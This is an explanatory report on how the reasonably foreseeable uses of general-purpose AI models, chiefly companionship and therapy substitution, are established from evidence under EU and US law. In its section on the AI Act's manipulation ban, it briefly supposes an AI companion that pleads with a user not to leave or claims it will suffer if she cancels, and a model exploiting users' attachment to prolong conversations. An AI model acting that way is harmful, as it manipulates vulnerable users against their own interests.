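# Establishing the Reasonably Foreseeable Uses of a General-Purpose AI Model from Evidence

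## What it means to foresee a use of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. The same model can draft a letter, find a bug in a program and keep someone company at night, and its developer doesn't have to plan for each use separately. Under several laws, developers still have duties regarding uses they should have foreseen, including uses they never named. Depending on the law, they may have to assess the risks of such a use, warn people about it or pay for the resulting harm.

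Suppose a company sells a chatbot as an all-round assistant for writing, study and everyday questions. Some customers treat it as a friend, and others bring it the panic attacks or grief that they might have taken to a therapist. The company's advertising mentions neither use, and the company may regret both. Whether it should have tested how the chatbot responds to suicidal users depends largely on whether it should have expected them. That question has to be answered from evidence, but disputes about it easily become confused because people mean different things by a "use", by "expected" and even by "the company".

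### Models, systems and who can see what

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a model. ChatGPT, an app that ran on GPT-4o for a time, is an AI system. The European Commission treats an interface as a component of a system, so a model with a chat window is usually a system. The distinction matters because companies advertise systems and people form habits around them. The definitions of purpose and misuse in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, also apply to systems.

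A provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of its models and of ChatGPT. A start-up that builds a homework app on an OpenAI model becomes the provider of that app, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority, such as a school that gives the homework app to its pupils. Someone who chats with ChatGPT at home is a user, not a provider or deployer.

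These parties see very different things. A company that runs its own chatbot holds usage logs, the records of conversations and account activity, and can sort them automatically. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) did this with about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* likewise covers only consumer plans. Neither study covers the products that other firms build on the same models. In the case of the homework app, the start-up deals directly with users, and how much the model's provider can see depends on the contract and the technical set-up.

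Deployers can also be unaware of how a model is used. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who, without management's knowledge, screens job applications with a tool whose terms forbid it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own machine without sending the developer any logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that developers of open models may be ill-equipped to track impact directly, and suggests looking to distribution channels instead.

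Outsiders see the least of how a model is used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that usage after release was among the most opaque topics. The party best placed to know about a use is therefore often the provider whose duty is in dispute. A provider may plead ignorance because it could not see a use or because it never looked, but the second plea is much weaker.

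### Four groups of uses

Uses can be sorted by whether the provider intended them, whether it permits them and whether it could expect them. Drafting a cover letter with a general-purpose assistant is an intended use. Chatting with Claude out of loneliness is unintended but permitted. Anthropic states that it did not design Claude for emotional support and connection, but it studies that use and does not forbid it. Sexual roleplay with Claude is prohibited but predictable, since a provider that writes a rule against a use has already thought of it. Anthropic's usage policy bans sexually explicit content and the company trains Claude to discourage it, but its researchers still created a category for sexual roleplay and looked for it.

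The last group is remote uses, such as a beekeeper playing a chatbot's synthetic voice into a hive to calm the bees. The product can be used this way, but no sensible provider would have planned for it.

For a general-purpose product, the hardest line to draw is between intended and permitted uses. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance quoted in CEE Legal Matters, distinguishes designing a system for a purpose from merely not preventing it. Regulators might reply that a provider that lists a use in its acceptable-use policy has acknowledged it as a function of the system. The line is even less clear when a provider describes its product's uses broadly. OpenAI reports that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor, and lists "Expressing", which includes personal reflection and play, as one of three patterns of use. This describes customers' behaviour and is far from an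 offer of companionship, but a company that publishes it will find it harder to argue later that it never had personal conversation in mind.

Some providers respond to the legal uncertainty by banning more uses in their terms. Without enforcement, a ban does little to change how many people will try a use, so the use remains about as foreseeable as before. The European term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can include both permitted and prohibited uses, since it covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The lonely user who chats with the model in the evening can be a "misuser" in this sense without having done anything wrong.

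### Defining companionship use and therapy substitution

Companionship use means talking to a chatbot mainly for company, friendship or romance. A person labelling transcripts should apply this label when the user wants the contact itself, such as affection, relief from loneliness or a continuing relationship, rather than a product of it, such as a plan or a fact. The labelling instructions in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) are similar. They cover conversations in which the user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or mutual emotional connection from the assistant or from a character it plays. Anthropic labels romantic roleplay separately, so its companionship category is narrower than the definition above.

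The number of people counted as using a model for companionship depends on whether the count includes only those who use it mainly for that purpose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) instructs its labeller, a language model, to mark a survey answer as relational if it contains any sign of relational use, even if that is not the main purpose. Someone who describes a chatbot as "helper, adviser, mentor" therefore counts as both a productivity user and a relational one, but would not count as a companionship user under a "mainly" rule. The any-sign rule suits a search for early traces of a use, but it will produce a larger number, which readers cannot interpret unless they know which rule the researchers applied.

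It is also safer to label conversations than people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the main purpose stated by users of Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, with their descriptions of the chatbot and their messages to it. Many who gave a main purpose other than companionship still called the chatbot a friend or had companion-like conversations with it.

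Therapy substitution means using a chatbot for mental health help that a person would otherwise seek from a professional, or cannot get from one. A transcript usually shows whether the user asked for this kind of help, but not whether they would otherwise have sought a professional or were unable to get one. In a therapy-like conversation, the user brings distress, symptoms or a harmful pattern of thought and asks for assessment, treatment or help in coping. Anthropic's category of "psychotherapy or counseling" is somewhat wider because it also includes marital, vocational and educational problems.

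The other part is what the person would have done without the chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) notes that transcripts cannot show whom the user would have asked instead, although some users volunteer that they could not reach or afford a professional. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed adults with recent mental health concerns who had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and the most common reason given for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. For many of them, the chatbot may have replaced talking to a friend rather than seeing a therapist. A count of therapy-like conversations, if the labels are accurate, therefore gives only an upper limit on how many replaced therapy, and a researcher needs users' own accounts to make a closer estimate.

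Companionship and therapy deserve separate labels even though people often discuss them together. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a language model to label posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, with only 364 in both sets. Distinctive words included "trauma" and "anxiety" in the therapy posts and "personality" and "friend" in the companionship posts. These are posts about using a chatbot, and the two uses may overlap more in actual conversations with one.

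Most disagreements between labellers will come from cases like these:

| Conversation | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks once whether to text an ex after a breakup. | Neither | The user wants help with a decision. |
| The same user comes back most nights because the flat feels empty. | Companionship use | The user wants the contact itself. |
| A user rehearses telling her mother that she is moving abroad. | Neither | The chatbot is practice for a human conversation. |
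| A user describes weeks of panic attacks and asks for exercises to stop them. | Therapy-like | It becomes substitution if the user indicates that the chatbot takes a professional's place. |
| A counsellor drafts case notes. | Neither | This is work about therapy. |
| A user directs a love story between two invented characters. | Neither | It becomes companionship use if the user treats a character as a partner. |
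| A user seeking help with grief starts to confide in the chatbot as a friend. | Therapy-like and companionship use | The purpose changes partway through, so both labels apply. |

Whether the rehearsal counts as relational use depends on the written rule. *Living with AI Companions* includes any use of a chatbot to strengthen ties with other people, so its labeller could well count the daughter's practice run. The grief case is common enough to need its own rule. Anthropic noticed that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship, though the user had come for something else. *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study with users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, describes the same movement between practical and emotional talk as "fluid use". One woman in the study kept one Replika as a friend and another as a mentor.

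Two readers who follow rules like these should usually agree. Anthropic had three people settle their differences on 11 conversations and then label 100 independently. Their labels for the type of conversation matched Claude's 84.3% of the time, the lowest agreement among the labels the company checked. The company had already merged psychotherapy with counselling because the two categories overlapped heavily in its pilot studies.

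### Possible, happening, foreseeable

Even once the labels are fixed, people arguing about chatbots confuse three different claims about a use. The claim that companionship use is possible means that the system can sustain it. A tester who spends an hour coaxing affectionate replies from a chatbot has shown this, but hasn't learned whether any customer does the same. The claim that companionship use is happening means that real people use the system this way. One genuine conversation is enough to prove this, but not to show that the use is common.

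Companionship use was foreseeable if a careful provider would have expected it by a given date, based on information it had or could reasonably have obtained. This is partly a judgment about what care requires, so counts alone can't settle it. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders record whether someone used a system outside its intended purpose, but they are instructed not to decide whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which the instructions treat as a legal question.

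A use can be foreseeable before anyone has tried it. For example, a provider that gives a chatbot a warm voice and a memory for personal details can expect people to use it for companionship. A use can also happen without having been foreseeable, as the first beekeeper's did, but once reports of it reach the provider, the same use by other beekeepers is foreseeable. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), product liability cases routinely draw on manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards were "known or knowable". "Knowable" includes what a company could have found out, so a use can be foreseeable even if the provider never looked for it.

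### Why the date matters

Whether a use is foreseeable can change within months, as GPT-4o illustrates. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on the model, records that some users in early testing wrote as if they were forming a bond with it, for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances seemed benign and called for more study. Dai and colleagues trace public posts about therapy and emotional attachment back to March 2023, more than a year before GPT-4o came out. Both kinds of post began to increase soon after its release on 13 May 2024.

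Someone judging OpenAI's decision to launch may rely on the earlier posts and any test results available by then, but not on the later climb. Someone judging how OpenAI ran the product that winter may use the climb as well. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that raised an alert as early as October 2024 when they replayed the forum's history through it. This is useful evidence, but they ran the replay knowing what had happened later, and the version of their method trained only on the earliest posts raised no alert. October 2024 is best read as a date by which a company with a good tool, monitoring the right topic, could have known from public posts alone. OpenAI also had its own logs, and Dai and colleagues make no claim about what it knew internally.

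Each piece of evidence also has several dates. OpenAI published the system card in August 2024, about three months after the launch, so the company had the testers' remarks before the public did. The date OpenAI received the remarks matters for a claim about what it knew, while the publication date matters for a claim about what a competitor should have learned from OpenAI's experience.

Providers also keep changing their products after the first release. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024 and an advanced voice mode that July, and either change could make a chatbot more appealing as a companion. After each such update, the provider should reconsider which uses to expect, with more evidence than it had before. The AI Act's definitions allow for this by including post-market monitoring, in which a provider collects and reviews experience from actual use.

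Before release, a provider can draw on experiments with users, the history of earlier and rival products, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave in harmful or unexpected ways. After release, it can also use usage logs, surveys, interviews, posts on public forums, complaints and lawsuits. Company documents, from advertisements to internal risk assessments, are produced both before and after release. Red-teaming mostly helps show whether a use is possible, while logs, surveys and forums help show whether it is happening. Company documents and complaints can establish the date of notice, which is when the provider knew of a use or a harm, or had been told enough to know.

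## What European law asks providers to foresee

European Union laws differ in how they treat foreseeable use. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its duties to systems with certain purposes, and foreseeable misuse mostly matters once a system is in a regulated class. Medical device law depends only on a product's intended purpose. Product safety and liability law depend on how people can be expected to use a product, whatever its maker intended. A chatbot that keeps lonely people company can therefore fall under one of these laws but not another.

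### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

In the official text on the European Commission's website, Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for a system, including the setting and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

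A regulator can establish the intended purpose from the provider's documents alone, but needs evidence about how people behave to establish foreseeable misuse. A provider can narrow the intended purpose by rewriting its documents, but any predictable use it removes from them becomes foreseeable misuse.

The duty to act on both comes from the European Commission's *Article 9*, which applies only to high-risk systems, the class with the Act's heaviest obligations. A provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate any risks that emerge from monitoring after release, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce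 through design or adequate technical information.

The Act is somewhat less demanding about foreseeable misuse than about intended use. Article 9 requires testing to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but has no matching requirement for misuse. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes foreseeable misuse as the product of "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the system. Providers should warn of such misuse in the instructions for use. They need not give the system extra training to address it, though the recital encourages them to consider doing so.

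A provider might sell an algebra tutor that also marks pupils' work. Assessing what pupils have learned is a high-risk use, so Article 9 would apply. Some pupils will predictably start to confide in a tutor that is patient, friendly and available late at night. The provider would have to evaluate the risk from this companionship even though it sold the system to teach algebra. Article 9(9) also requires it to consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s.

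### Who carries the duty when the purpose changes

A provider can't control what others do with its system through documents alone, so the European Commission's *Article 25* moves the provider's duties when someone else changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The deployer or other third party that made the change becomes the provider of the high-risk system, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems.

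The original provider must still help the new one. Since an amendment of July 2026, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a good reason to include such a clause, whatever they expect customers to do.

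Article 25 doesn't apply when someone turns a general assistant into a companion, because the result isn't high-risk. A clinic that adopts the same assistant to treat depression might trigger it, since a medical purpose can make a system high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists separate Commission guidelines on Article 25 among several sets still in development.

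### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The definition of intended purpose works well for a product with one use, but it is much harder to apply to an assistant whose maker advertises it for almost anything. The European Commission addressed this problem on 19 May 2026 in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

If a company sells an assistant "for all your work", the regulator starts with the company's materials. These include the instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation listed in Article 3(12), as well as the contracts, terms of service and usage policies added in paragraph 12. If they present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", the Commission would treat high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants as part of the intended purpose, unless the materials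 consistently limit the system's application or exclude those uses. The whole system would then count as high-risk. Under the draft, this applies "in particular" where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

The company could then forbid use in recruitment in its terms, but that would not be enough if its overall presentation, examples or product positioning still promoted the use. A demonstration video in which the assistant sorts CVs, for example, would make the ban ineffective. The company has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its materials. Paragraph 12 doesn't mention technical blocks, so on its wording a provider could apparently stay out of the high-risk class just by keeping its documents consistent.

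This reasoning is in tension with a point the draft restates two paragraphs earlier, that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. In paragraph 12, the fact that a use is foreseeable helps to place it inside that purpose. The two passages can be reconciled if regulators use foreseeability only to interpret provider documents that leave the purpose vague, and not to override clear ones. The draft doesn't state this limit, and the final version should.

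No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the passage may not survive. The consultation closed on 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the Commission scheduled adoption for the end of the year. Even the final guidelines won't bind anyone, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will still carry weight. *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, from the compliance firm Secure Privacy, advises that a provider who departs from them will need to document its reasons.

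### The dispute over who fixes the purpose

On one view, someone who puts a general tool to a high-risk use has given it a new purpose and should carry a provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applications, in breach of its terms. The employer may then have become a provider without noticing. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" for such companies.

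Smith (2026) takes the opposite view in a commentary, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. Smith quotes paragraph 12 as the key passage and observes that it changes the assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants. Large model providers object that this reading would classify almost every general model as high-risk, because a general model can be used for anything, according to *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* by abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum.

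He replies that the providers misread the Commission's rule, because paragraph 12 makes an exception for any provider that genuinely limits high-risk uses. He adds that providers already train their models to refuse requests for weapons instructions, so they can restrict other uses too. His reading of the paragraph is accurate, but the comparison with weapons is weaker. A request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognisable from its content, but someone who pastes in ten CVs and asks for a summary may be hiring, or may be a careers adviser preparing a class.

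The Act does not fully support either camp. Article 3(12) ties purpose to what the provider intends and states in its materials, so one customer's private decision can't change it for everyone else. The July 2026 amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), likewise describes a system's intended purpose as "determined by the provider", though in a passage explaining safety components. On the other hand, Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose. If a general purpose always included every high-risk use, that reference would cover almost nothing.

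Under the most defensible reading, who counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends on the original provider's conduct. If Microsoft consistently excludes recruitment as a use of Copilot, an employer who ranks CVs with it becomes the provider in Microsoft's place. If Microsoft's sales examples show Copilot ranking CVs, the system was high-risk from the start, Microsoft is its provider and the employer is a deployer.

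The dispute also affects companionship uses. If a general assistant becomes high-risk because its provider never excluded recruitment, Article 9 applies to the system, and its wording isn't limited to the use that triggered the classification. The provider would then have to evaluate the risks to lonely or suicidal users as well. It is unsettled whether the provider could limit its compliance work to the high-risk functions, which abeldantas suggests as one option.

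### Why companionship is not a listed high-risk use

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the law requires an outside body to check the product. The second covers systems whose use is listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of the listed uses involve a system that judges people or affects their access to something, such as a job, a loan or a school place. A companion chatbot does neither, and the list does not include friendship, romance or emotional support.

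Annex III's entry on emotion recognition comes close to covering companion products, but the Commission's text of Article 3(39) limits the term to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. A chatbot that infers sadness from typed words is outside the definition, while one meant to detect it in the user's voice may well be inside. Adding a voice feature could therefore change a companion product's legal position.

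The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight existing areas. Companionship fits none of them, so adding it would require Parliament and the Council to legislate. For now, transparency is the AI Act duty most certain to apply to an ordinary companion chatbot. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that chatbots have had to tell users they are interacting with AI since 2 August 2026. A provider can fully comply with that duty without knowing anything about why people use its product.

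### Manipulation and exploitation

The Act's bans apply to every AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities among the practices prohibited since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only when the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with similar conditions on distortion and harm.

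An AI companion that pleads with a user not to leave, or warns that it will suffer if she cancels her subscription, could meet the first part of the manipulation test. A regulator would still need to show a distorted decision and significant harm. The law does not prohibit warmth or a user's attachment in themselves. Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, although many lonely users will be old, disabled or very young.

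Both bans cover distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the system, so a provider can't defend itself merely by showing that it meant well. Usage evidence is relevant because the effects appear in what users do. Under the Act's preamble, regulators may be unable to presume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. This protection weakens as the provider sees the same pattern more often in its logs.

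A newer ban makes foreseeability part of the prohibition itself. Since 2 December 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 has prohibited systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a provider that intended this, and also one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose system makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Those safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report.

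Under this rule, the provider of a general image generator can't rely on the generator's stated purpose. The outcome depends on the system's capabilities, its safeguards and the reports the company receives. Parliament and the Council chose this approach for one narrow kind of harm, and no equivalent rule exists for emotional dependence.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Software used as a substitute for therapy may be a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as the diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease, including anxiety disorders. The label, instructions, promotional statements and clinical evaluation establish the manufacturer's intention.

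That definition looks much like Article 3(12) of the AI Act, but in medical device law a predictable medical use doesn't make a product a medical device if its manufacturer has no medical purpose for it. In *Brain Products* (2012), decided under the earlier directive, the Court of Justice considered a system that recorded human brain activity but was not intended by its maker for medical use. The Court held that the law could not require a product to be certified as a medical device if its manufacturer had not conceived it for medical purposes. The preamble to the 2017 regulation similarly excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a healthcare setting, and software for lifestyle and well-being.

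A general assistant does not become a medical device just because thousands of people describe panic attacks to it. If a company advertises the same model as a treatment for panic disorder, the product is probably a medical device. A footnote stating that the product "is not medical advice" doesn't change this, because promotional statements are part of the intended purpose. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as an app that offers "exercises for anxious moments" and avoids the word "treatment".

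Medical device software that informs decisions about diagnosis or therapy is generally in class IIa or higher, which requires certification by an outside body. An AI system in one of these classes is also high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 9 requires its provider to examine foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines can't easily bring general chatbots into this category, since a product must first meet medical device law's own definition of a device. The result is somewhat perverse, because a company that openly offers treatment faces these duties while a general provider, whose product may reach far more people in distress, can fall outside them.

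### Product safety and product liability

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, addresses use more directly. It defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only minimal acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. It also covers products not meant for consumers if consumers are likely to use them. Manufacturers must analyse the risks before sale and consider the people who will use the product, especially vulnerable groups such as children. The preamble mentions risks to mental health from connected products.

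The AI Act's preamble describes this regulation as a safety net for AI products that are not high-risk. It clearly covers a talking companion toy for children. Whether it covers a chatbot that exists only as an app is less certain, because the regulation defines a product as an "item" and lawyers disagree about whether software alone qualifies.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes that doubt for claims about harm by expressly making software a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and it already takes into account how people could reasonably be expected to use them.

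Under Article 7 of the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", along with other circumstances such as how the manufacturer presents it and the needs of the group it is intended for. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. That would seem to easily cover a teenager who treats a chatbot as a confidant.

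A manufacturer also can't make a defective product safe by warning users about everything that might go wrong. Claimants can recover for medically recognised damage to psychological health, which may include diagnosed depression but would not include ordinary disappointment with a chatbot.

Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Foreseeable use here means what people could reasonably be expected to do with the product, so a court need not establish what any particular manager knew. Internal evidence can still matter, because a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order its disclosure, and the court will presume a defect if the company refuses to comply.

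Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a model provider may be liable for a companion app built on its model if the defect lies in the model. And while a manufacturer keeps control of its software through updates, a court can judge the software's safety as of a date after the original release. A provider that adds memory and a warmer voice two years after release therefore can't rely only on what it could have expected at release.

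### What the Code of Practice asks of the largest models

All of these rules concern systems or products. The AI Act also has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the most demanding of these duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must assess and reduce risks on a European scale. To show how they do so, most of the leading developers rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

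The Code's safety chapter includes four measures on use. Measure 3.1 has providers gather information before and after release that doesn't depend on testing the particular model. The listed methods include interviews, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release, with examples that include user feedback, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and watching public forums and social media for patterns of use. The alert system that Dai and colleagues tried out on old Reddit posts would fit this description.

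The other two measures concern the report that a provider gives to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.1, the provider describes how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. Under Measure 7.3, it explains its assumptions about use and about the systems that others will build the model into, along with its uncertainties. These reports help establish what a company foresaw. A provider that reports heavy companionship use to the AI Office can't later claim that it didn't foresee that use. If it omits the use, it will have to explain why it didn't find the use in its own research.

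The Code lists surveys and forum monitoring as examples that a provider can choose from, so a company can follow it without surveying lonely users. All four measures are for assessing systemic risk, and they don't require a general inventory of what people do with a model. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Code also lacks the legal presumption of compliance that official technical standards provide.

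### Whether emotional dependence is a systemic risk

How much can be learned about companionship from these measures therefore depends on whether emotional dependence can be a systemic risk. Article 3(65), in the Commission's text, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

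Dependence could meet the second and third conditions. If even a small share of a popular chatbot's users became harmfully dependent on it, this could be a public health problem, and a model's tendency to foster dependence would carry over to the many apps built on it. The Code also gives risks to public mental health as an example of what providers should consider when they list risks.

The first condition is the main obstacle. People formed attachments to Replika years before today's models existed, which suggests that dependence doesn't require the most advanced capabilities. A provider could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to its model. The counterargument would be that long memory, natural speech and better prediction of what a user wants to hear make attachment deeper or more common. Someone would have to compare stronger and weaker models to support that claim.

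The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which fits most companionship use poorly. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot may not have been the target of any strategy. A model that had learned to prolong conversations by exploiting the attachment of millions of users would come closer to the Code's description.

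The better reading is that emotional dependence can count as a systemic risk but does not automatically. Providers should include it among the risks they consider, because the Code points them towards mental health, and give evidence for their conclusion. Leaving it out because nobody intended the model as a companion would be a mistake, since systemic risk depends on foreseeable effects, not intended purpose.

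### The amended timetable

Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates for the bans and for the duties for models didn't change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions in Article 3 and the original bans, including manipulation and exploitation |
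| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| After 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products newly placed on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
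| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including Articles 9 and 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, including medical devices |

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, its provider needs to comply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for a chatbot that its provider rebuilds around a new model every few months. That will depend largely on which updates regulators regard as significant.

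Article 9 contains the AI Act's most explicit duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse, but it will not apply to Annex III systems for another year. Until then, a European case about people using AI for companionship or in place of therapy is more likely to rest on the Act's bans, its duties for the largest models, or product liability law.

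## What American law counts as intended or foreseeable

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so a chatbot provider's duties regarding companionship and therapy come from three bodies of law. Under medical device law, those duties depend on what the maker intends. Under negligence and product liability law, they depend on what the maker should have expected people to do. Under state companion chatbot statutes, they depend mostly on what the system can do, regardless of what its maker intended or expected.

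How much a fact proves can vary greatly from one test to another. Suppose a company learns from its logs that thousands of customers describe panic attacks to its general assistant. That knowledge is some evidence that the company intends a medical use and strong evidence that it should expect one, but it is almost irrelevant to whether the assistant can sustain a relationship.

### Intended use in medical device law

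The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and reviews many of them before sale. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) reproduces the legal definition of a device from section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The part most relevant to chatbots covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or meant to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software meant to treat panic disorder fits this definition. Software meant to keep a lonely person company does not easily fit, unless its maker also means it to treat something like depression. Section 520(o) of the Act excludes software functions intended for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle if they are unrelated to diseases or conditions.

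The rule for establishing intent, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. In one criminal trial, the judge told the jury that this meant what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, based on all the relevant information, so executives' private hopes are not decisive.

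Under the regulation, the FDA can infer intent from what the firm says (for example, in labelling, advertising, or oral or written statements), from the product's design or composition, and from the circumstances of its distribution. For example, it can infer intent when the firm knows that people offer or use the product "for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised". The intended use can change after the product goes on sale.

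The FDA's rule is considerably broader than the European one, under which a manufacturer's own materials largely settle whether software is a medical device. The FDA defended its approach in the preamble to the 2021 version of the regulation (Federal Register, 2021). Some comments on the proposed rule had argued that only promotional claims should count. The FDA replied that firms could then escape regulation by saying nothing or by printing a false disclaimer. It cited a case against people accused of selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, where buyers needed no label to know what the gas was for. It also cited a case about surgeons' gloves that the manufacturer said were not for medical procedures, although its only customer bought them solely for that purpose.

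A product's design can also be evidence against a firm. The preamble cites a "therapeutic massager" that uses ultrasonic waves, which do not physically massage tissue. In its 2020 proposal for the rule, the FDA mentioned products labelled as laser pointers but intended by their sellers as treatments for diseases such as cancer.

### Whether knowing about a use is enough

Under the regulation, the FDA will not treat a firm as intending an unapproved new use of a device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way. Doctors may use an approved device for an unapproved purpose when they judge it right for a patient, and the FDA generally doesn't interfere. In 2021, the FDA removed the regulation's final sentence, which had required a maker that knew of an unapproved use to supply adequate labelling for it.

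The limit applies only to use by health care providers, not consumers. The preamble defines health care providers as people with a state licence or other authorisation to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products professionally. The limit also applies only to devices that the FDA has approved, cleared, authorised or exempted from premarket notification. A footnote confirms that the FDA's position doesn't extend to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use". A general chatbot is not marketed as a medical product, and most of its users are members of the public, so the chatbot's provider can't rely on this limit.

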